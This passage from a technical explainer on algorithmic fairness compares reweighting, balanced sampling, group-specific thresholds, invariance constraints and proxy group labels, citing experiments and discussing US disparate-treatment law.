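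Balanced sampling gets the same effect by drawing people more or less often instead of weighting them. Someone drawn 1.5 times as often contributes 1.5 times as much to the gradient on average. A stricter version draws equally from all four combinations of group and label, which also makes the two groups equal in size and the two labels equally common.

Neither method measures the gap between groups, so neither guarantees that it will close. Even a network that predicted repayment perfectly would keep a demographic parity gap of 30 points. Weights also have little effect once a network fits every training example. If it gives each correct label a probability of 99.9%, each loss is 0.001, and multiplying that by 1.5 changes almost nothing.

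Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, tested balanced sampling on 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. They made 95% of the images grayscale in five classes and 95% colour in the other five, so that colour stood in for group membership. Plain training gave 89.0% accuracy on colour images. A network trained only on grayscale images reached 93.0% on the same test, because it had never learned to use colour to identify the object. On a test set with equal numbers of colour and grayscale images, balanced sampling raised accuracy only from 88.5% to 89.1%. Training loss reached zero both with and without balanced sampling.

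Balanced sampling did much better on CelebA. Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict 39 labels and scored it on 34 of them, giving men and women equal weight. The score was average precision, which measures how well the network ranks positive photographs above negative ones. Balanced sampling raised it from 74.7% to 77.6%, more than any other method they tried. They attribute the better result to the size of the dataset, its milder skew and the similarity of the two groups' photographs.

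### A separate last layer for each group

Another option keeps one shared encoder but gives each group its own last layer. Each training example updates the shared encoder and its own group's last layer. Group membership is constant within a group, so it cannot help distinguish the labels there, and each last layer has to use other information.

At test time, Wang and colleagues add up the raw outputs of all the last layers and choose the category with the highest total, so they do not need to know the image's group. This gave 92.0% accuracy on the object photographs, compared with 88.9% when they used only the last layer that matched the image's group, because each layer had trained on few examples of half the classes. On CelebA, the summed version scored 76.3%, better than plain training but worse than balanced sampling. Results improved for every label where at least 80% of the positive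 photographs showed one sex, but got worse for some less skewed labels, since each last layer trains on only part of the data.

The method changes the network, but it adds no fairness term and has no penalty weight to tune. It also has no setting for reaching a chosen gap between groups.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Threshold adjustment does offer such a setting. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, which gives the decisions in the original lending table. The lender then keeps this threshold for group A, where 80% of creditworthy people get a loan, and lowers it for group B. The scores are roughly accurate, so about a third of the people who score between 0.3 and 0.4 repay.

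| Threshold for group B | Creditworthy people approved, of 30 | Others approved, of 70 | True positive rate gap | Correct decisions, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 7 | 20 points | 161 |
| 0.4 | 21 | 11 | 10 points | 160 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 17 | 0 points | 157 |

Thresholds between these values give intermediate results, and if many people share a score, the lender can approve a random fraction of them. The developer can therefore use the same trained network for every compromise between plain training and exact equality, and can compare the trade-offs before choosing one.

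Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity never needs more than one fixed threshold per group, provided that the scores vary continuously. Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates must match too. At a threshold of 0.3, the false positive rate is 24% in group B, compared with 20% in group A. The score separates good borrowers from bad ones better in group A, and no threshold in group B can give both a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. To equalize the odds, the lender has to make the decisions in group A worse by approving or refusing some people at random. Decisions about everyone are therefore only as good as the score allows for the group where it is least informative.

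Hardt and colleagues also prove that adjusting the decisions can be as good as any other method. Suppose each score is the true probability of repayment given everything known about the applicant, including group. Among people with the same group and the same probability, the expected number of errors and the error rates depend only on how many get a loan, not on which ones. The lender can therefore use only score and group without increasing the expected loss. Imperfect scores may give a group a different true or false positive rate than the ideal scores would at the same threshold. The extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest such difference across all groups and thresholds. For a loss between 0 and 1, a largest difference of one percentage point adds at most 0.028.

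### Unprocessing 11,000 models

Many papers report methods that beat threshold adjustment. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trace these results to two unfair comparisons. Researchers usually adjusted thresholds until the error rates were exactly equal, but let the rival method leave a small gap, which kept its accuracy higher. The rival method also often started from a better model.

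For the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the most accurate group-specific decisions for any permitted gap between groups. In one of their examples, exact equality required random decisions, but allowing a gap of 5 points did not.

Cruz and Hardt use unprocessing to compare models that differ in both accuracy and group disparity. They take a model trained with a fairness method and choose the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy measures how good the model's scores are. Suppose a fairness-trained model has 80% accuracy and a 3-point gap between groups, while a plain model has 83% accuracy and a 15-point gap, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the first model's accuracy to only 82%, its scores are worse than the plain model's, and adjusting the plain model's thresholds to reach a 3-point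 gap should give at least 80% accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, 1,000 in each of 11 scenarios. In each scenario, they trained 20 combinations of model and fairness method 50 times each, with different settings. The scenarios were built from six datasets of between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. Most of the tasks, such as predicting income or employment, used US census data with four racial groups. In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate and adjusted only that model's thresholds, for a range of permitted gaps between groups.

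On new data, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. Solving the linear program took seconds, while one popular fairness method took about ten times as long to train as the plain model.

The result strongly supports choosing the trade-off after training. It supports training without a fairness method less strongly, because the most accurate model on three of the five main census tasks had been trained with one. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may simply benefit from more computation.

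The experiment also provides little evidence about deep networks. All the data were tables rather than images or text, and the best model was always a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, which tend to do very well on tables. Cruz and Hardt think these trees came close to the true probabilities, as the theorem requires. None of the fairness methods they tested used an adversary or penalised differences between whole distributions of scores. Other researchers have constructed cases in which threshold adjustment is not optimal, although Cruz and Hardt found none among the 11,000 models.

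### Thresholds on deep networks

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) adjusted the decisions of four image networks that predicted the CelebA label "attractive". The demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 35–43 points to 2 or less, and accuracy fell from 77–80% to 71–73%. Much of that loss was unavoidable, because the share of people labeled "attractive" differs by 33 points between men and women. With groups of equal size, predicting the label at the same rate for both would misclassify at least 16% of people.

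Thresholds are hard to adjust for deep networks because most of their scores lie very close to 0 or 1, so a small shift changes either almost no decisions or a great many. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic therefore randomise decisions near the threshold, with the chance of a positive decision rising steadily from 0 to 1 across a narrow band of scores. An earlier method without randomness left gaps of 8 and 15 points on the two larger networks. The older randomised method of Hardt and colleagues also closed the gap, but accuracy fell to 66–68%.

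The reweighting ratio can also be applied after training, by multiplying the probability of each label by its weight and rescaling. With the weights from the lending example, a probability of 0.6 for a member of group A drops to 0.45, which reverses the decision, but a probability of 0.99 drops only to 0.98. On CelebA, where most scores were this extreme, the correction left gaps of 24 to 38 points.

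Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022) tested ways to reduce group disparities in medical classifiers in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*. In their two networks, the true positive rate for pneumonia differed by 14 points between white and Hispanic patients. The method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts the decisions, reduced this gap to 1 point or less but lowered balanced accuracy from 73% to 70%. Two methods that changed the trained network, by fine-tuning it on the mean gap or by switching off neurons, left gaps of 8 to 11 points. For a smaller gap between the sexes, of about 5 points on another condition, those two methods worked about as well as adjusting the decisions. Unlike adjusting the decisions, they do not require the hospital to know a new patient's group.

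### When adjusting thresholds backfires

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's widely used ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, ranging from criminal justice to farm lending. Two of the eight used the same law school data, and none of the models was a deep network. When the tool was set to equalise the share of positive predictions across groups, the demographic parity gap shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points. It grew in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points.

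Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The criminal justice test set, for example, included one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants, and the gap was measured between the best- and worst-treated groups. When Narla left out such small groups, the gap shrank in all four cases. The fifth failure came from a model of student performance that had memorised its training data. Thresholds chosen on those data raised the gap from 24 points to 36, while thresholds chosen on held-out students lowered it to less than 1. Deep networks can also memorise their training data, so their thresholds should be chosen on held-out data too.

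The harm in the cases with small gaps is less clear than the count suggests. The largest increase in a gap was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, in predicting which farm businesses would default. But the tool, unlike the original model, was also set to maximise balanced accuracy, and the share of businesses predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. A gap of 3 points was hardly possible when the share was about 2%, and it is small relative to the new share. Narla acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of the fairness constraint from the effect of this change of goal.

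The same change can improve a fairness measure while making decisions worse for everyone. In consumer lending, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, although only 20% actually defaulted.

### What thresholds and rebalancing require

Group-specific thresholds need each person's group at the moment of decision. Many organisations lack this information, and using it can be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for instance, bars employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. Many people would also object on principle. In the lending example with a threshold of 0.3 for group B, an applicant who scores 0.4 gets a loan in group B but is refused in group A. Reweighting, balanced sampling and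 separate last layers with summed outputs avoid this requirement because they use the group only during training. The penalties also avoid it, although a penalised network may still infer the group from other inputs.

Thresholds also cannot change how a network ranks people within a group. If the scores in group B were pure noise, no threshold could pick out its creditworthy members, and equalized odds would force the lender to decide at random in group A as well. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the lender then loses money from its poor predictions and has a reason to collect better data. But the poor decisions also harm people in both groups. A method that acts during training can lead the network to learn features that work better for group B, if the inputs contain any.

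The theorem does not remove this objection, because it guarantees little when the scores are far from the true probabilities, as they may be for a group with few training examples. Changing the thresholds also does not help with later predictions made from the same representation, and it is awkward for tasks with many categories. Occupation prediction has 28 competing scores, so a developer would need a separate correction for every combination of occupation and sex, and would have to estimate some of them from very few people.

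Rebalancing depends even more on having enough people in each combination of group and label. Oversampling a rare combination repeats the same few examples, which a deep network can memorise. When Wang and colleagues replaced the grayscale images with pictures from a different collection, balanced sampling lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6% because the network overfitted the few repeated pictures. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports that disparities grow when training data are limited and that existing remedies in general become much less effective.

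If a dataset has no examples of some combination of group and label, the reweighting formula divides by zero. Wang and colleagues had to drop five CelebA labels from their evaluation, including "goatee" and "moustache", because at least one combination of sex and label had no photographs. Collecting more data is the obvious remedy when a dataset underrepresents a group, but it is less useful when, as Wang and colleagues point out, the dataset accurately reflects a skew in the world.

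## Does hiding the group from the model make its decisions fair?

Adversarial training rests on the idea that a network cannot discriminate between two groups if it cannot tell them apart. The opposing view is that group membership is often part of the evidence. For example, breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a network that loses all information about sex will misjudge some patients.

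Developers can narrow the gaps between groups without hiding group membership from the model. Wasserstein Fair Classification did so on biographies, even though a probe could still predict gender from the representation. Whether hiding the group is enough to make decisions fair depends on the kind of fairness the developer wants.

### What each kind of invariance guarantees

If the representation has the same distribution in every group (marginal invariance), demographic parity follows in three steps.

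1. The last layer and the threshold use only the representation. They divide all possible representations into those that lead to a positive decision and those that lead to a negative one, and the division is the same for everyone.
2. The share of a group that gets a positive decision is therefore the share whose representations fall on the positive side.
3. Under marginal invariance this share is equal in every group, so the demographic parity gap is zero.

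Under class-conditional invariance, the same steps apply separately to people with each true label. True positive rates and false positive rates are then both equal across groups, which is equalized odds.

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives both proofs and adds that neither result holds in reverse. For example, a lender can equalise approval rates at one threshold while the representation still reveals everyone's group.

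The two guarantees conflict when base rates differ. In the lending example, 60% of group A and 30% of group B repay, and the approval gap of 31 points splits into two parts:

approval gap = (0.6 × true positive rate gap + 0.4 × false positive rate gap) + 0.3 × (true positive rate − false positive rate in group B)

The bracketed term, 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points, comes from treating people with the same true label differently. The remaining 0.3 × (60 − 10) = 15 points come from the difference in base rates.

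Equalized odds removes the 16 points and leaves the gap due to base rates. Demographic parity requires the whole sum to be zero, so the bracket must be negative, which means the lender treats people in group A worse than people in group B with the same true label. Both criteria can hold only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The classifier is then useless, because the lender approves good and bad borrowers equally often.

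*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the same for whole representations. When base rates differ, a representation with both kinds of invariance holds no information about the label. The paper also proves that when the invariance is only approximate, the difference between a group's true and false positive rates can be at most the demographic parity gap plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps, divided by the difference in base rates. If the lender wanted the demographic parity gap and the larger error-rate gap to be 5 points each, the limit would be 10/30, or 33 points. The difference is now 60 points in group A and 50 in group B. In tests on three tabular datasets, fairness-trained encoders mostly kept much less information about the label than this limit allows.

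### How many errors demographic parity forces

Suppose that the base rate is 0.2 in one group and 0.5 in another. If a classifier marks a share q of a group positive and the base rate is p, it must be wrong about at least |p − q| of the group, because each error changes the number of positive predictions by only one. Demographic parity makes q the same in both groups, so the two error rates add up to at least

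|0.2 − q| + |0.5 − q| ≥ 0.3

Choosing q = 0.2 allows perfect predictions in the first group but forces an error rate of at least 30% in the second. Choosing q = 0.35 forces an error rate of at least 15% in each group, and no choice of q brings both rates below 15%.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general rule that under demographic parity the groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in their base rates. Any remaining parity gap lowers this minimum by the same amount, so a 10-point gap in the example would lower it from 30 points to 20.

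The bound applies to the sum of the groups' error rates, not to overall accuracy, so a small group can have all the error the bound requires with little effect on overall accuracy. If the group with a base rate of 0.5 made up a tenth of the population, an error rate of 30% in that group would add only 3 percentage points to the overall error rate.

The minimum matters little for a classifier whose two group error rates already sum to more than that. Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so the minimum sum is 19.7 points. Under plain training the two error rates already summed to 27.5 points. Adding an adversary with a penalty weight of 5 cut the demographic parity gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised the overall error rate only from 15.7% to 16.6%. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap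 by only another 0.4 points but increased the error rate to 20.1%.

### Testing both kinds of invariance

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. Besides Adult, the tabular datasets covered high-level occupations in the Dutch census, credit card default in Taiwan, reoffending among US defendants (COMPAS), and violent crime in US communities. The X-ray tasks, both from CheXpert, were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with men and women as the groups.

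They prepared four versions of each tabular dataset: one with its natural base rates, one with equal base rates, and two with half or three-quarters of the positive examples removed from the group that had fewer. They imposed invariance with Fair Normalizing Flows, which models each group's distribution explicitly and trains the representation to make the distributions match. The tabular experiments took 1,800 runs, including plain training, across seven penalty strengths, several network settings and three random starting points. On the X-rays, they compared the flows with an MMD penalty and an adversary in 60 runs.

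The table shows results for plain training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order, with half of the positive examples removed from the group with the lower base rate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Task | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
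|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 40 / 4 / 17 | 28 / 40 / 8 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 30 / 1 / 27 | 5 / 31 / 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 43 / 5 / 40 | 20 / 28 / 28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 7 / 1 / 4 | 8 / 14 / 1 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 21 / 2 / 10 | 15 / 11 / 4 |
| Edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 15 / 1 / 5 | 10 / 5 / 2 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 13 / 1 / 4 | 9 / 5 / 1 |

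On Adult, marginal invariance nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap, but the equalized odds gap rose from 28 points to 40 and AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Class-conditional invariance lowered the equalized odds gap to 8 points, with an AUROC of 0.86. Marginal invariance also led the model to overstate women's probability of a high income by an average of 12 points and understate men's by 11, whereas plain training led it to overstate women's by only 1.

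Splitting the approval gap into a part due to base rates and a part due to error rates explains why the tasks differ. On the Dutch data, class-conditional invariance made the error rates almost equal but left a parity gap of 27 points, so the base rates account for roughly that much. The gap under plain training was only slightly larger, at 30 points, and forcing it down to 1 point required very unequal error rates.

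For edema, differences in base rates account for only about 5 points of the 15-point gap under plain training. Reducing the gap to 1 point took it below the level at which the error rates are equal, but plain training had left it further above that level. The equalized odds gap therefore fell from 10 points to 5.

A weaker penalty stops closer to that level. At about half strength, marginal invariance left an equalized odds gap of 1.9 points for edema and 1.0 for cardiomegaly, about the same as the strongest class-conditional setting (1.6 and 1.4). Parikh and colleagues suspect that many earlier invariance methods succeeded because they removed group information only partially. Their own adversarial training results fit this explanation. The equalized odds gap for edema was only 3 points, even though a probe could still identify sex with an AUROC of about 0.95.

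### How far to trust these results

Class-conditional invariance failed on Communities and Crime, where the equalized odds gap rose from 20 points to 28. The dataset has only 1,994 communities, and Parikh and colleagues had fewer than 80 examples in one of the sets they needed to match. The gap varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Like rebalancing, matching distributions by label needs enough examples of every combination of group and label.

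The harm from marginal invariance depends on the decision threshold. For their main results, Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance lowered the equalized odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets, including from 39 points to 6 on Adult. They explain that the classifier then marks very few people positive, which shrinks every gap. Its accuracy on Adult was 78%, barely better than always predicting a low income. The gap rose at both thresholds only on the Dutch data. On Communities and Crime, their figures show a fall from 27 points to 19 at a threshold of 0.5, although they say that the gap rose at both thresholds there too.

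The class-conditional results are also inconsistent. On Adult, the equalized odds gap is 8 points in the main table but 41 to 48 points in an appendix table of individual runs. The appendix's comparison of thresholds agrees with the main table, so the individual runs may have used different settings. Until Parikh and colleagues explain the difference, the X-ray results are better evidence for class-conditional invariance than the tabular ones.

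The bound on error rates held in all 2,040 evaluations, and the theory does not depend on these experiments. The theory also supports the advice that a developer who wants equal error rates should not aim for marginal invariance when base rates differ substantially.

Developers can preserve more predictive performance by constraining only the final score instead of the whole representation. On the Dutch data, giving the score the same distribution in both groups led to an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 when the whole representation was constrained. The equalized odds gap was still 26 points, because both constraints force the score to satisfy demographic parity. A constraint can also be too weak to help. When Parikh and colleagues matched only the groups' average scores among people with the same label, the equalized odds gap stayed between 5 and 8 points, no real improvement over plain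 training.

Class-conditional invariance has another advantage when base rates change but people with a given label stay the same, for example when a disease becomes more common among women. The representations of sick women and sick men are still alike, so the error rates remain equal. Marginal invariance is lost, because the mix of sick and healthy women changes and moves the overall distributions for women and men apart. When Parikh and colleagues trained on equal base rates and tested on very unequal ones, the marginal version's demographic parity gap grew from 2 points to 19, while the class-conditional version's equalized odds gap fell from 5 to 3.

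Class-conditional invariance, which matches the groups' representations within each label, can still hide differences that matter. If men with a disease mostly have severe cases and women mostly mild ones, it gives some women with mild cases the same representation as men with severe ones, so a doctor could no longer use the model's score to decide whom to treat first.

### Whether the network needs the information

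*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing group information cannot improve predictions on data like the training data. The paper divides the input into features caused by the condition and features caused by group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these could be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin.

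If skin colour helps to predict the recorded diagnosis even after accounting for the lesion, removing it discards useful information. If it doesn't help, an ideally trained network would not use it, so removing it has no effect. Removal can have an effect without doing harm only if the training data link skin colour to the diagnosis in a way that will not hold where the network is used. Jones and colleagues describe three ways such a link can arise: the condition looks different in different groups, it is more common in one of them, or doctors label the groups differently.

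The weak point is the assumption of an ideal network, which has unlimited data and keeps only the information its task requires. Real networks keep more than that. Elazar and Goldberg found traces of race in a network trained on data where race had no connection with the label. In the X-ray experiments of Parikh and colleagues, a probe identified sex with an AUROC of 0.98 after plain training and about 0.6 after class-conditional training, while diagnostic AUROC fell by only 0.01. Most of the information about sex that the probe could read was therefore evidently unnecessary for the diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues recommend reducing group information to the minimum required for accurate and fair prediction rather than removing it all.

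### Penalised networks that infer the group

A penalty on predictions can make the group easier to read from the representation. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebA with the squared mean gap as the penalty. For each of 72 pairs of a label and a sensitive attribute, such as "smiling" and "young", they trained networks with 12 penalty weights. In 71 of the pairs, a linear probe on the last layer's input tended to identify the group more accurately as the weight increased. With "attractive" as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

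The penalty compares only the groups' average predictions, so a network can close the gap and stay close to the labels by raising one group's scores and lowering the other's. To do this, it needs information about which group each example belongs to. The toy model of Zhang and colleagues used this information explicitly, learning a negative weight for group membership.

Lohaus and colleagues then tested whether the penalised networks behave as if they used the group in this way. They trained an ordinary network with two outputs, a score f for the label and a score g for sex, and combined them:

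combined score = f + a × g + b

where a and b are constants. This amounts to using a different threshold for each inferred sex. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same representation, so a developer can merge them into a single last layer, and the result has the same structure as any other classifier.

With suitable constants, the combined score reproduced a penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random starting point. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's g with a typical value for the other sex. For the most strongly penalised "attractive" classifiers, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network. For "smiling", where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed. Because they made the swap in the combined score rather than in the penalised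 network, it shows how the decisions depend on apparent sex across many people but cannot prove why any one person was refused.

### The legal question

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice harms one group much more than others. An organisation that adds a penalty to avoid disparate impact may commit disparate treatment in the process. The 1991 ban on group-specific cutoff scores in employment tests applies even when the employer wants to help a disadvantaged group.

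Lohaus and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that disparate treatment can occur even if a classifier does not receive the protected characteristic when it makes decisions. Many machine learning papers assume that it cannot.

- Inferring a characteristic can be enough. In *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), the plaintiffs argued that location had served as a proxy for race.
- The combined score gives different decisions to people with the same original score because of their inferred sex, which is disparate treatment by design.
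- Courts accept systematically better treatment of otherwise similar people as indirect evidence of intent. A penalised network that makes practically the same decisions as the combined score is therefore open to the same charge.

They conclude that such penalties are probably unlawful in many US decisions about jobs, housing and education, and call for a change in the law. This is a 2022 argument by machine learning researchers, not a court ruling, and legal scholars disagreed at the time. Joshua Kroll and colleagues thought the safest course was to build non-discrimination into an algorithm's initial design. Jason Bent argued that using racial data with any fairness constraint, even if only in training, shows an intent to treat races differently. European law leaves more room for correcting indirect discrimination.

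The organisation's one possible defence is that adjusting a person's score corrects an error, but Lohaus and colleagues think this defence would succeed only in narrow circumstances. If the labels are known to be biased and do not measure performance directly, two people with the same score under plain training may not be in similar situations.

Lohaus and colleagues do not expect networks trained for invariance to reveal the group in the last layer, but they did not test any such networks. But invariance may not avoid the legal problem. Parikh and colleagues point out that if a disease looks different in two groups, the encoder may have to treat similar patients from different groups differently to make the groups' distributions match.

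### When hiding the group is the right aim

Supporters of invariance can point to evidence that networks use group membership as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The more accurately a probe could predict the group from a model's representation, the larger the model's gap in error rates between groups tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was predicting that an X-ray shows no disease, and 0.59 for sex when the task was detecting a collapsed lung.

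Plain training to detect an enlarged heart produced a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training closed this gap while keeping AUROC similar. Models that encoded less demographic information were also often the fairest at other hospitals. However, fairer models tended to predict probabilities that were less reliable for some groups than for others.

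*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing for shortcuts by checking, across models, whether the gap between groups correlates with how strongly the model encodes the group. This correlation is more informative than a probe's accuracy alone, but it does not prove that the encoding causes the gap, since a change in training settings can affect both. If the gap does not change with the encoding, a developer has little reason to remove information about the group from the model.

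Comparison with radiologists also suggests that networks encode more information about race than diagnosis requires. The X-ray network that Yang and colleagues tested in 2025 encoded significantly more information about patients' race than radiologists could extract, although the radiologists were just as accurate at diagnosing several conditions.

Invariance can bring the groups' overall error rates closer together. Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference between these rates is at most the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for the two groups. If the labels are nearly noise-free and the same rule suits both groups, marginal invariance keeps the difference small. Their experiment on the Adult dataset shows how much this result depends on those conditions. The demographic parity gap fell by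 almost 16 points, but the difference in error rates fell only from 11.5 points to 10.6.

The case for marginal invariance is strongest when the labels reflect past discrimination. Suppose that the recorded base rates are again 0.2 and 0.5, but that half of the people in each group are truly qualified. Past decision-makers wrongly recorded three in five of the qualified people in the first group as unqualified. A classifier that identified every qualified person correctly would satisfy demographic parity and make no real errors. Measured against the records, however, it would be wrong about 30% of the first group, so the unavoidable "error" of 0.3 would come entirely from mistakes in the labels.

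Equalized odds relies on the recorded labels, so it does not protect against bias in them. But if the labels are accurate and only 20% of a group are qualified, marking half of the group positive would be wrong about at least 30% of the group. Biased and accurate labels can look the same, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a later outcome that the original decision-makers could not influence.

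## How accurate must the group classifier be?

The penalty has to compare groups, whichever fairness criterion a developer chooses. If a classifier supplies the group labels, it will put some people in the wrong group, so training reduces the gap between predicted groups, which may differ from the true gap. The number of errors often matters less than whether they are related to the task classifier's scores.

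### Errors unrelated to the score

Suppose that within each true group, the people whom the group classifier gets wrong have the same average score as the people it gets right. Each predicted group is then a mixture of the two true groups, and its mean score is a weighted average of theirs. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

measured gap = true gap × [P(truly A | predicted A) + P(truly B | predicted B) − 1]

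In the batch that illustrated the direct penalties, the mean score was 0.70 in group A and 0.40 in group B. If both probabilities in the formula are 0.9, predicted group A has a mean of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67, and predicted group B has a mean of 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.43. The measured gap is 0.24, which is 0.8 times the true gap of 0.30.

These probabilities differ from the group classifier's accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people belong to group B and the classifier labels 90% of each group correctly. It places 90 members of group B and 90 members of group A in group B, so only half of predicted group B is correct. Predicted group A is 98.8% correct, so the factor is 0.49. Because group B is small, the gap between the predicted groups is only about half the true gap, even with 90% accuracy.

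This kind of shrinkage does little harm in training. As long as the factor is above zero, the measured gap is zero exactly when the true gap is zero, and a developer can make up for a factor of 0.8 by raising the penalty weight λ by a quarter. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the errors in the group labels are random in this way, a developer who sets a limit on the gap has to change only the limit. With a factor of 0.8, a developer who wants the true gap below 5 points has to keep the measured gap below 4.

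*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) derives an equivalent formula for the true positive rate gap. It implies that when two groups are the same size, a given number of classifier errors hides the most of the gap if both groups have the same error rate. Misclassifying 30% of each group leaves 40% of the gap visible. Misclassifying 60% of one group and none of the other leaves 62.5% visible, because one predicted group then contains only its true members.

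They also tested whether dividing by the factor recovers the true gap. Their task classifier used a footballer's age and overall rating to predict whether he earned more than the median wage, and their group classifier used his name to predict whether he was English or German. The true gap averaged 14 points, and the uncorrected estimate was off by 8.3 points on average. Dividing by a factor estimated from 250 players of known nationality reduced the error to 4.6 points. With only 100 such players, the error was 5.4 points, while measuring the gap directly on those 100 players gave an error of 8.4 points.

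The correction worked because a player's name adds little information about his rating once his nationality and wage bracket are known. On the Adult dataset, where both classifiers used nearly the same inputs, the uncorrected estimate was more accurate than the corrected one.

### Errors that follow the score

A deep task classifier and its group classifier usually take the same text or image as input, so their outputs are likely to be related even within a group. For example, if a female surgeon's biography reads like a typical man's, the wording may lead the group classifier to label her male and the task classifier to recognise her as a surgeon. If there are many such women, their correct classifications are counted as men's, and the measured gap is larger than the true gap.

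The group classifier's errors can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a lender has 100 creditworthy applicants from each group, and the group classifier labels everyone in the suburbs as group A and everyone in the city as group B.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs (labelled A) | 70 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 70 of 100 |
| City (labelled B) | 10 of 10 | 60 of 90 | 70 of 100 |
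| Total | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

The group classifier labels 90% of people correctly. The lender favours group A both inside and outside the city, but it also favours people in the city, where most of group B lives. As a result, the true gap is 20 points but the measured gap is zero, so a penalty on the measured gap would have no effect.

Five more misclassified people in each group are enough to reverse the sign of the measured gap. If 15 members of group A live in the city and all get loans, while 15 members of group B live in the suburbs and none do, the measured approval rates are 65% for group A and 75% for group B. The penalty would then raise scores in the suburbs and lower them in the city, which would widen the true gap.

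Training can create this problem even if it was absent at the start. The model can lower the penalty through any change that closes the measured gap, including raising scores only for the members of group A whom the group classifier mistakes for group B. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that demographic parity between predicted groups does not in general produce parity between the true groups, even if the group classifier always picks the more probable group given the inputs. In its simulations, some disparity remained no matter how strictly the method enforced parity between the predicted groups.

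Insurance data show both effects at once. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and assigned each the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. They then predicted race from names and addresses, using a version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding that adds first names. 73.9% of the voters labelled Black were Black, and 86.1% of those labelled white were white.

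According to the recorded labels, Black voters paid $2.66 a month more than white voters. If the labelling errors had been unrelated to premiums within each race, using predicted labels would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71. Instead, the measured gap was $3.42, because premiums and predicted race both depend on where people live, and this widened the gap by more than the labelling errors narrowed it. For Hispanic voters the two effects nearly cancelled, with a true gap of $3.55 and a measured one of $3.32.

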